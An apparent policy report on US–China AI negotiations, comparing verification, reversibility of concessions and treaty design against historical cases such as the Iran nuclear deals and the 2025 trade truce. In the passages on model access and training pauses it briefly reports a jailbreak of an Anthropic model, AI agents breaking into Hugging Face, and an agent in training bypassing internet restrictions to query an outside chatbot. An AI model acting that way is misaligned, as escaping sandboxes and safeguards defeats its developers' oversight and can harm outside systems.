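Exchanging testing methods could also help both sides. Sheehan observes that American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese regulators have more experience with compulsory registration and testing. How much an exchange would reveal depends on the topic. Asia Society suggests that biological, nuclear and similar weapons may be the easiest topic to start with, since neither government wants outsiders to have them. Cyber capabilities are more sensitive because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models.

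The United States already has work on nuclear misuse that it could offer to share. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The agency and the company also developed a filter for dangerous requests and are sharing the method with other developers, though sharing it with Beijing would be a much bigger step.

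Each side can see what the other presents at a meeting, but not whether anyone uses it afterwards. Sheehan thinks conversation still reveals a good deal, because it often shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk. Unofficial exchanges have also lasted well. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua that has held twelve rounds since 2019, despite a trade war and a crisis over Taiwan. But private foundations paid for it and neither government had to defend it at home, so its survival is weak evidence that official talks would last.

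#### Human control

A statement that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons requires governments to reveal almost nothing and give up little, at least if both already want people in charge. It is also nearly impossible to verify, because launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. A trade dispute is unlikely to undo such a statement, because it doesn't depend on meetings that either government could cancel, and retracting it would alarm other countries.

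Limits on AI in nuclear weapons are difficult to extend to other military uses. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls nuclear weapons probably "a class of one" because he sees no other military field in which the United States and China would both willingly give up the advantages of AI. The understanding on military decisions that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit is too vague to serve as a counterexample.

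#### Training compute

Of the possible limits, a cap on the computing power used to train a model would fall most unevenly on American and Chinese firms. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese firms also use American chips, so the gap in the computing power available to them is smaller. Even so, a high cap would restrain only American firms, while one low enough to restrain Chinese firms could erase much of the American lead.

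China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, argues that the two governments could arrange audits of large training runs because only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier. The small number does make known laboratories easier to audit, but undeclared training runs are the greater worry, and inspectors who could find one might also see secrets. American chip restrictions exist to limit China's computing power, so negotiators could not keep talks about large training runs separate from export controls.

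### How much to attempt

The dispute over ambition is partly about why a government would restrain itself. In *parallel restraint*, a government limits itself for its own reasons and would continue if the other side stopped. In *reciprocal restraint*, it limits itself only while the other side does the same. Parallel restraint survives a quarrel more easily because there is no bargain to break, but it cannot get a government to do more than it already wanted to do. Reciprocal restraint can, but each side's compliance then depends on whether it believes the other is complying.

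Sheehan argues for what he calls "AI safety in parallel". He expects the most important decisions to happen inside each country and sees two modest purposes for contact between them. Each side can learn how to make its own systems safer, and each can see what the other is doing, so that neither simply assumes its rival has abandoned safety to win. He hopes the talks will give each side confidence that the other's officials understand the risks, but he does not expect them to create trust in the other side's intentions.

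MacCarthy and Schonander use the idea of parallel action to argue for technical exchange without bargaining. Experts from both governments would meet often to compare how they test models and reduce a short list of risks. They would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms, and neither side would adopt safeguards in exchange for promises from the other. The governments might agree on red lines later, after routine contact had restored some trust.

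This approach works only for safeguards that a government considers to be in its own interest. A government that values speed more than a particular safeguard will skip it, and its rival will have nothing to offer in exchange for adopting it. Better information could even speed up the race if it showed that the other side was doing very little about safety. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough. It also works poorly for incident warnings, since a government that reports its own accidents for two years and hears nothing back will probably stop.

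MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave out Chinese access to the strongest American models and any pressure on China to stop releasing its models openly. They argue that Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. They are probably right, but the agreement would then not restrict one way dangerous capabilities could reach non-state actors, the group many experts would put first on the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander would still let the two sides discuss how to make open models more secure, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem.

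R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any formal framework or binding commitment and cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as an example of useful contact. The hotline fits this position poorly because the two governments created it by signing an agreement in 1963.

Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants the talks to produce a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. With red lines agreed beforehand, officials in an emergency would know what is serious enough to call the other capital about.

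However, Triolo's list mixes fairly easy subjects with very hard ones. Both governments have reason to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. But Washington already accuses China of stealing American AI technology, so a red line against model theft would sound like another accusation. Both governments also use cyber operations, and neither will readily say which of its own attacks would go too far.

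Red lines also need someone who can tell when a system has crossed one. Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution with both the technical skill and the authority to make that judgment. In the United States, the government's testing centre, CAISI, has the most expertise in evaluating frontier models but cannot block a release. The White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June administration officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

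McGuire wants constraints on both countries, but only in the long run, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander present them as a goal for the current dialogue. McGuire expects China to refuse meaningful limits while it hopes to catch up, so he would first put pressure on it by closing the loopholes in American chip controls and extending the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. Beijing might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own development in return for modest ones on the United States. Bessent also links talks to the American lead. Domino Theory reported that he told CNBC the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us".

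The Cold War gives this theory less support than McGuire suggests. He credits the Cuban missile crisis with making the first nuclear agreements possible, and the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests followed within a year. But the superpowers did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. China may have drawn a similar lesson, since Kimmel sees it racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind. A larger American lead could therefore make China more eager to catch up but no more willing to sign an agreement. McGuire also gives no calculation for his figure of eighteen to twenty-four months. And if the United States gained such a lead, it might see less need for an agreement that limited its own systems.

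Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree on much else, but they all want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. Sheehan argues that safety work needs sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make if it sees the work as a concession. Washington can keep chip controls off its own agenda, but it cannot stop Beijing from raising them, as Chinese delegates did in Geneva in 2024, or from cancelling a meeting because of them. According to Domino Theory, Triolo worries that tighter controls would antagonise China and that deeper safety talks might not survive the consequences.

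The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite new American chip rules, but this is only weak evidence against Triolo's worry, because the discussion of AI there required little of either side. The same officials lead the AI and trade talks, so either government could easily link the two subjects.

### Can rivals keep one subject apart from their quarrels?

Two pairs of older arrangements help answer this question. In each pair, one arrangement continued through a wider dispute and the other did not.

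During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other, and some collided. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the two navies agreed to stay clear of each other's formations, signal their movements and avoid simulated attacks. They also committed to meeting every year to review how the rules were working. Those reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

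The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has given the United States and China a forum for discussing safety at sea since 1998. China pulled back from contacts after the American bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999 and again after a mid-air collision in 2001. In August 2022 it cancelled the forum's meetings, along with defence policy talks and planned talks between regional commanders. Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military channels in November 2023, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024, after a gap of about twenty months.

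The other pair comes from India and Pakistan. A 1988 agreement bars each country from attacking the other's nuclear installations and requires them to exchange lists of those sites every 1 January. They have done so every year since 1992, including in January 2026, less than eight months after four days of fighting.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan, survived their wars of 1965 and 1971. On 23 April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India put the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan ended what India called its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement in the attack. The treaty has no provision allowing one side to suspend it.

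| | Incidents at Sea Agreement | US–China military channels | Lists of nuclear sites | Indus Waters Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Collisions between two navies that met across the world | Encounters mostly near China, where Beijing objects to the American presence | One list a year, with little to gain by stopping | Water for most of Pakistan's irrigated farmland |
| Publicity | Low | High, with public cancellations | A short yearly announcement, with the lists kept secret | High in both countries |
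| Officials | Senior naval officers | Working-level officers, defence officials and regional commanders | Diplomats | Engineers, until India's cabinet took over in 2025 |
| Routine | Yearly review | Regular maritime talks | Fixed date, no meeting | Yearly meeting, which had lapsed after 2022 |

The two maritime cases differ in both stakes and publicity. American and Soviet ships could harass each other, so both navies gained from the rules. China has less to gain from safer encounters near its coast, since they may also make it easier for American forces to stay there. A public cancellation also let Beijing show its anger over Taiwan without using force.

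Routine meetings are a weaker explanation, because both maritime arrangements had them. Godek and Elmgren nonetheless use the US–China maritime forum as a model for AI, arguing that dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The forum's history supports only the narrower claim that such talks can resume after a break. An AI incident line modelled on it could be out of use for more than a year, possibly during the crisis the governments built it to handle.

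The Indian and Pakistani cases make a better comparison because they involved the same countries and the same crisis. If India had stopped sending its list, it would have put almost no pressure on Pakistan. But India threatened Pakistan's farms by suspending the river treaty, and lost little itself because it lies upstream. The rank of the officials explains less, because specialists or diplomats handled the routine work in both cases.

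The river treaty's earlier record should also make negotiators cautious. In early 2022, the treaty would have looked like proof that two enemies could keep sharing water despite their wars. But India asked to renegotiate it in January 2023, more than two years before the Pahalgam attack, so anger over the attack may not have been India's only reason for suspending it.

On this reading, an incident line is more like the lists, since neither side would gain much by stopping it. A compute cap would be more like the river treaty if one country could resume training faster than the other, because that country could threaten to leave whenever it wanted a concession on another issue.

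Two pairs of arrangements are too few to prove that stakes or publicity caused the difference. In both pairs, the arrangement that continued was less publicized and also gave the parties less to gain by stopping, so it is impossible to separate the effects of publicity and stakes. The maritime cases also involved different rivals, decades and crises. All four arrangements are well known partly because of what happened to them, which makes them a poor sample. A convincing answer would need dozens of agreements, chosen without regard to how they ended.

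## Matching concessions so that both sides can take them back

Governments that trade concessions usually consider what each one is worth, but they also need to consider how fast each side could take its own back. Suppose country A suspends an export ban and country B dismantles a large data centre in return. A can restore the ban in a day, but B needs a year to rebuild. During that year, A would still have what it wanted and B would have nothing in return. A could use the gap to demand more, much as India could put pressure on Pakistan over the Indus. B's government can foresee this before signing, so it may refuse the exchange, ask for payment in advance or keep a second data centre hidden as insurance.

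### Time, cost and what the other side keeps

Negotiators can compare concessions by how long each takes to reverse, what the reversal costs, and what the other side keeps afterwards. Suppose A lifts a ban in return for B dismantling a data centre that earned $100 million a month, and rebuilding the data centre would take twelve months and cost $500 million. If A left without warning, B would lose $1.7 billion in earnings and rebuilding costs, while A could restore its ban for almost nothing. If A had to give four months' notice and keep the ban lifted in the meantime, B could start rebuilding at once. B would then have neither its data centre nor A's concession for only eight months, and its loss would fall to $1.3 billion.

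B could do far better by switching the data centre off and leaving it intact. If B could restart it in two weeks for $20 million, A's departure would cost B about $70 million.

These invented figures leave out what A keeps. If A's engineers had inspected the data centre and learned how it worked, B could not take that knowledge back by restarting. The figures also count a lost month only as lost revenue, but in a close technological race the time might matter more than the money.

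If B switches its data centre off, A gains less than if B dismantled it, because B could restart in secret, or announce its departure and be training again within a fortnight. Easy reversal protects the side that makes a concession but worries the other side, so negotiators cannot simply make everything as reversible as possible. The two sides' losses do not have to be equal, but each government needs to believe that it could bear the other's sudden departure and that the other would also lose something by leaving.

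### The interim deal with Iran

The clearest attempt at such an exchange is the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), which Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) concluded in Geneva on 24 November. Iran would freeze much of its nuclear programme for six months in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration called the relief "limited, temporary, targeted, and reversible", as Katzman and Kerr noted in *Interim Agreement on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013).

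Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent. Its most sensitive material was uranium already enriched to 20 percent, much closer to weapons grade than most power-reactor fuel. Iran would dilute part of this stock to 5 percent or less and keep the rest as an oxide for making research-reactor fuel. It also promised not to have a production line for turning the oxide back into the gas that centrifuges enrich.

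Most of the other measures were freezes. Iran would not start its idle centrifuges or install more, and it would build new ones only to replace broken machines. It would not start up its unfinished reactor at Arak or move fuel or heavy water to the site. None of this required Iran to destroy a building or a machine. Iran could have resumed 20 percent enrichment fairly quickly, though inspectors with daily access to its two enrichment plants would probably have noticed. The dilution was harder to undo, because Iran would have had to enrich the same uranium again.

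Iran could also continue its existing enrichment research, provided it did not use the work to accumulate enriched uranium. The freeze therefore kept Iran's equipment roughly as it was, but Iran could still learn more about enrichment.

In return, the United States and the European Union suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemical exports and its trade in precious metals, and the United States also suspended sanctions on Iran's car industry. Both paused their efforts to cut Iran's oil sales further. AG Friedensforschung, a German peace-research group, put the relief at about $7 billion over six months. According to OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, $4.2 billion of Iran's own restricted funds would become available during that period.

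Money is a hard concession to reverse because a government cannot suspend a payment it has already made. The six powers therefore released the funds in instalments, so that they could withhold the rest if Iran broke the deal. The Iranian news report *Iran to receive remaining $4.2 billion of blocked funds* counted eight instalments in the first six months, averaging about $525 million each.

When the powers extended the deal, they kept the relief at the same monthly pace. Cohen (2014) testified to a US Senate committee that Iran would get $2.8 billion over the next four months ($700 million a month) if it kept its commitments and took some additional steps. The United States could also revoke the relief at any time if Iran failed to comply, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

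Most of the economic pressure stayed in place throughout. According to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension*, Iran still could not freely use the great majority of its roughly $100 billion in foreign holdings, and oil sanctions were expected to cost it another $15 billion during the four-month extension. That was more than five times what the powers were releasing.

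The original term ran from 20 January to 20 July 2014 and could be renewed only if both sides agreed. They extended it to 24 November 2014 and then to 30 June 2015. OFAC (2015) extended the relief by another week when the talks continued past that deadline. The negotiators had aimed to finish a permanent agreement within a year but needed almost twenty months.

The interim deal lasted long enough for the parties to finish negotiating the final agreement, which is a point in favour of its design. But Iran was still losing far more to sanctions than it was getting back, so it had a strong reason to stay for the larger relief a final agreement would bring. A reversible exchange between two governments that expected nothing better afterwards might not have lasted as long.

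### The 2015 deal and its one-sided snapback

The final agreement of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, required concessions that were slower to undo. Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and cut its installed centrifuges from roughly 19,000 to 6,000. It also removed the core of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete. Restoring the reactor would have taken years. The centrifuge cut was easier to reverse, because Iran was allowed to store the surplus machines under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitoring instead of destroying them.

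The other powers lifted sanctions on oil, banking and much else. They worried that Iran would collect the benefits and then cheat, and that Russia or China would veto any attempt to punish it at the UN Security Council. To address this, they used a *snapback* procedure, which restores lifted penalties quickly after a breach. Any participant could notify the Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments. The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution continuing the relief, or the old UN sanctions would return. A single permanent member could therefore bring back the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

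Iran had no comparable protection. The text recorded Iran's position that it could stop meeting its commitments, in whole or in part, if sanctions returned. But Iran had no procedure for making the United States restore sanctions relief or for recovering what it had given up in the meantime.

This imbalance mattered when Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, even though the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He could restore American sanctions under American law without using the snapback, and he did so in two stages by November. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project in Iran rather than risk American penalties. The benefits of sanctions relief came slowly because companies need years to plan an investment, but they could be lost quickly because one announcement can make companies cancel.

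Iran kept to its limits for another year while it tried to get compensation from Europe. From May 2019 it abandoned them in steps about sixty days apart. It exceeded the cap on its uranium stockpile, then the cap on enrichment, then the limits on centrifuge research. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site, and in January 2020 it said it no longer accepted any operational limits. Iranian officials insisted they could reverse every step if the other side returned to the deal.

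Iran could largely reverse its early steps by diluting or exporting the extra uranium. Its research was much less reversible, because engineers who had learned to run advanced centrifuges would still know how after the machines went back into storage. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above any level it had reached before the 2013 freeze.

The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most members of the Security Council said it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025. The Council did not vote to continue the relief, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, about three weeks before the option would have expired. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid, and at the start of 2026 governments still disagreed about whether the sanctions were in force.

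Russia and China could not block the procedure, as its designers intended. But it restored only the penalties, not the limits on Iran's programme. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran had then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Afterwards the agency could not verify where the material was.

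Reversibility therefore let each government take back its concessions. The United States could restore its sanctions, Iran could restart its centrifuges, and the Europeans could bring back UN penalties. But it did not preserve what the parties had agreed to achieve or return them to their positions in 2015. Iran had lost years of oil income and gained technical knowledge, while the other powers faced a larger nuclear programme that they could monitor less closely.

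The history of the Iran nuclear deal is better evidence against uneven reversibility than against reversibility in general, though several critics of easy exit might take it as support. The deal did not formally provide an easy exit. It was a political commitment, and the American president could leave with little immediate harm to his own country, while Iran had by then poured concrete into a reactor.

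### The trade truce

The United States and China came closer to an even exchange in their trade truce of November 2025, because each side mostly suspended rules that it could restore on paper. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the export controls on rare earths it had announced that October. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Washington would suspend for a year its Affiliates Rule, which extends US export restrictions to any foreign company at least half-owned by companies on a US blacklist.

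The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspends the restrictions and schedules their return on 10 November 2026. American officials could therefore take the concession back without a new decision, and needed one only to extend it.

China also kept its export-control system. It had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. The White House claimed that China's new general licences amounted to a "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, disagreed. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), she said that China had suspended restrictions aimed at the United States but kept its system of export controls.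 General licensing requirements remained, as did a separate ban on exports to American military users. Glaser's reading fits the record better, because China could not have kept suspending a ban it had removed.

Neither side let its restrictions return when the year ended. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months, as Reuters reported in *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). The Affiliates Rule is now due to return after 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a law firm's note to exporters, warns that the suspension is not a repeal and advises companies to prepare for the rule now. China also extended its suspension of rare earth controls to 10 January and its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January.

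The truce has gone less smoothly than these dates suggest. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reported that Bessent had urged China to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately". A former senior US official told the newspaper that some in the government believed China had "overpromised and underdelivered", particularly on critical minerals. A government can take back part of its concession unannounced by issuing licences slowly, and the other side may struggle to prove it.

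Both governments have also added pressure through measures the truce does not cover. China's commerce ministry said Washington's November chip rules violated understandings between the two leaders. It warned of countermeasures but extended the minerals suspension anyway, according to Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A day after the extension, Washington proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The German investor article *US-China-Handel* (2026) says the proposal includes an alternative rate of up to 40 percent if the truce fails.

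Even so, the suspended measures have stayed suspended through more than a year of friction. One plausible reason is that the concessions match, so if either government reinstated its measures, the other could do the same within days. Another is that both sides were hurt in 2025 and may not want to repeat it. Chinese export controls hurt American industry badly enough that year to help force Washington to back down. The truce is also not perfectly reversible. American buyers keep the minerals they import during the suspension, and if they build up stocks, a restored ban will hurt them less than it would have in 2025. China also cannot undo some of its other promises once it has kept them, such as buying at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025.

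### AI concessions compared

The same comparison shows how differently AI measures would behave if an agreement ended.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Cost of reversing | What the other side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Immediate for future reports | Low, mainly the loss of the rival's reports | Everything in past reports |
| Testing methods | Immediate for future exchanges, never for methods already shared | Low | The methods |
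| Access to a model on its developer's servers | Hours or days | Lost customers and trust | Answers, code and discoveries from the model |
| Chip sales | A day for future orders, never for delivered chips | Lost sales | Delivered chips and any models trained on them |
| Compute cap | Days if data centres are ready, months or more if not | Delayed training and any idle equipment | Any lead it gained by cheating or by catching up |
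| Training pause | Days or weeks if staff and equipment are ready | Delayed products and research | Any lead it gained during the pause |

A government can easily stop sharing incident reports and testing methods, but it has no control over what it has already sent. That is tolerable when the information is of modest value. A warning that a model has escaped soon loses its value, but a method for drawing out a model's ability to attack computer networks might stay useful for years.

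#### Access to models

Access is easier to withdraw than knowledge if users reach the model through its developer's servers and never hold the weights. The US government demonstrated this in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. Amazon then warned the government of a *jailbreak*, a way around those safeguards, as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The government said the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

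On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off the same day for every customer, including Americans, perhaps because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

Access came back more slowly and in stages. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reported that the government first let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models. But two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that Washington still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Both accounts could be right if the company kept limiting access by agreement with the government after the formal order ended.

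According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right in his letter to Anthropic to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Those promises included reporting malicious use of its models to the government.

If Washington ever offered China access to an American model, it could withdraw that access in a day. This would make access a safe concession for the United States but an unreliable one for China. A Chinese bank that used the model to find holes in its software could keep the repairs but might lose the model in the middle of an attack. Beijing would be unwise to give up something permanent in exchange. Such an offer is unlikely, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei has refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

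Access to an AI model can also be harder to take back than it seems. A rival with enough access might keep part of the model's capability by training its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation. And no government can withdraw access to a model that users have already downloaded.

#### Chips and limits on training

A government that sells chips can refuse further orders, but it cannot recall chips it has already delivered and may not know where they are. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, diverted chips to China.

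MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any deal in which Washington allows China stronger chips and Beijing restricts its open models in return. Such a deal would also be harder for Washington to take back than for Beijing, because China could resume open releases the day after the last chips arrived and would have the chips for years. Renting China computing power in a data centre outside the country would be easier to reverse, because the owner could cut off the service and keep the machines. However, Washington's November chip rules restricted such rentals as well.

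How quickly a country can reverse a compute cap depends on what happens to its data centres under the cap. If they stand ready, developers could start larger training runs within days. If the cap leads companies to cancel construction, recovery would take much longer. Finke cites estimates that the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take twelve months. American companies have far more chips than Chinese ones, so they could probably expand faster once a cap ended. China would therefore have reason to fear that a sudden American exit would leave it further behind than before.

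Finke also points out that a compute cap would not stop progress, since developers could still improve their algorithms and training data. When the cap ended, they could apply those improvements to much larger training runs. A government that left would therefore resume from a stronger position than it held when it signed.

AI companies stopped and restarted some of their work in 2026, which suggests that a pause in training can also be reversed. After agents built on its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release and lasted two weeks, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic,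 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The pause covered the remaining training and tool use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards.

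These pauses show that a company can halt chosen kinds of training for a few weeks and resume them with its staff and equipment in place. They are weaker evidence about a pause agreed between governments, because each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and neither made its pause depend on a Chinese developer doing the same. A pause of a year would also be harder to reverse than one of two weeks, because engineers might take other jobs and companies might give the idle chips to other work they would then be reluctant to interrupt.

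#### Which concessions to exchange

Exchanging like for like avoids many of these problems. If each government sends incident reports, either can stop at once, and neither loses much beyond the information it has already sent. But two pauses are less equal than they look if one country can restart in days and the other needs months. The governments could narrow this gap by letting both countries keep their data centres staffed and powered for permitted work, though this would also make cheating easier.

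When one side has to give something permanent, the payments to Iran suggest dividing it into pieces that the giver could accept losing. A government could share one testing method and wait for one of similar value in return before sharing the next. If it sold chips in exchange for a limit on training, it could deliver a small batch each quarter and stop if the buyer broke the limit. The buyer would keep the earlier batches, so the seller would have to plan for that possible loss from the start.

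Just as Iran put centrifuges in storage, a country could put some of its AI chips in sealed storage that the other side could inspect. It could get the chips back within weeks, and the other side would find out when the seal was broken.

Neither method helps much against a secret training run that could decide the rivalry. In that case, whether the other side could detect the run in time would matter more than the size of each instalment.

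## Setting the duration and the rules for leaving

Two governments that have matched their concessions still have to decide how long the exchange lasts and when either may stop. If they cap the computing power used to train AI, for example, they can set an end date or leave the cap open-ended. They also need to decide whether either may exceed the cap in an emergency, and how much notice each must give before leaving.

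Laurence Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Leaving has to be easy enough that governments will sign, but not so easy that they quit whenever compliance becomes inconvenient.

### Why uncertain states choose a fixed term

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a permanent agreement is often no more serious than a temporary one. Governments usually have a fair idea of what an agreement will bring them at first, but they cannot foresee the events that will later change who gains from it. A government that might lose badly under a permanent agreement has reason to refuse it, or to break it once the losses arrive. Under a short agreement, each government only has to be better off keeping its word until the end date, when it can renegotiate with better information.

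Her main example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted shares that could change. The exporters could not have settled this permanently, so they agreed on quotas for a limited period and revised them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent in 1983. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation lasted about 25 years.

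A cap on AI training would raise a similar dispute. The United States would want to preserve its lead, and China, which expects to catch up, would not want to make today's gap permanent. Under a two-year cap, China would have to accept the gap for only two years.

Koremenos tested her theory on a random sample of 234 UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, concluded between 1925 and 2004. One set of coders judged what problems the parties faced, including how uncertain they were about future gains, and another recorded each agreement's terms. About 60 percent of the agreements involved high uncertainty about future gains. Most had a fixed term, including over 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones, according to her book *The Continent of International Law*. In an earlier test, *Contracting around International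 Uncertainty* (2005), she found that states were more likely to choose a fixed term when they were more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less likely when a fixed term was more burdensome.

These results support the claim that governments choose fixed terms for good reasons. They are weaker evidence that fixed terms make cooperation last, because the tests examine what negotiators wrote, not whether the parties complied. The sample also leaves out negotiations that failed, and few of the agreements resemble a deal between rivals over a military technology. An earlier working paper by Koremenos (2009), also called *The Continent of International Law*, reported high uncertainty in 68 percent of security agreements, but its sample included only 25 such agreements.

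Renegotiation also helps only if the parties have learned something. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos models states that learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they want a short term. But chance events can hide the agreement's effects, and the harder those effects are to see, the less the states gain from renegotiating. An AI incident line could easily have this problem, because the two governments would learn little from a year in which neither used it. They might learn more from a second year on the same terms than from a new negotiation.

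Short agreements are also quicker to conclude. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when an agreement had no fixed term, probably because governments hold out longer for good terms when they will be bound by them for longer. Some of the difference may arise because difficult subjects take longer to negotiate anyway. Speed matters in AI because a cap that took three years to negotiate might apply to technology that was no longer in use.

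### Escape clauses and their price

A government sometimes needs to exceed a limit without wanting to end the agreement. After a cyberattack, for example, it might want to train a larger defensive model than the cap allows. An escape clause would let it do so without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner model such clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments in the model have promised each other low tariffs, but each faces sudden, unpredictable pressure from industries at home. If there is no escape clause, a government under heavy pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. The clause lets it raise a tariff temporarily instead, in return for accepting a penalty.

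The penalty for using the escape clause has to be high enough to deter casual use but lower than the loss from leaving the agreement. Suppose a government gains 2 points from exceeding a limit in normal times and 20 in an emergency, and would lose 15 by leaving. With a penalty of 1 point, it will use the clause all the time and the limit will have no effect. With a penalty of 18, it will leave in an emergency because it loses less that way. With a penalty of 6, it will comply in normal times, use the clause in an emergency and stay in the agreement. Accepting the penalty also shows its partners that the pressure is real and that it intends to return to the rules.

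In broad terms, Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country temporarily block a surge of imports that is seriously harming its industry. If it cannot agree on compensation with the exporting countries, those countries may withdraw trade concessions of similar value.

Negotiators could include an escape clause that lets a government exceed a compute cap if it announces the training run, opens it to inspection and lets the other side carry out an extra run of the same size. The last condition would probably deter the most, because it removes much of the advantage of exceeding the cap. But unlike a tariff raised in an emergency, a trained model can't be undone when the emergency is over. The government could promise to delete the weights, but nobody else could be sure that it had kept no copy. An escape clause therefore suits temporary uses of computing power, such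 as running more copies of an existing model, better than training a new one.

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found escape clauses in 19 percent of the agreements she sampled and withdrawal clauses in 70 percent. Only 13 of the agreements had neither a fixed term nor one of these clauses. The details of the clauses vary a good deal, and she argues that they matter. For instance, some escape clauses require a state to get approval before using them, which makes abuse harder.

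### The last-day problem

A fixed term protects a government against uncertainty, but both sides also know when their cooperation will end. Suppose two governments agree to a one-year cap and decide each month whether to comply. Each gains 3 points a month if both comply and 1 if both race. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gains 5 and the other gains nothing.

In the twelfth and final month, neither side has any later cooperation to protect, so both cheat. Both can foresee this in the eleventh month. Complying then will not persuade the other side to comply in the twelfth, so they cheat in the eleventh month too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so both cheat from the first day.

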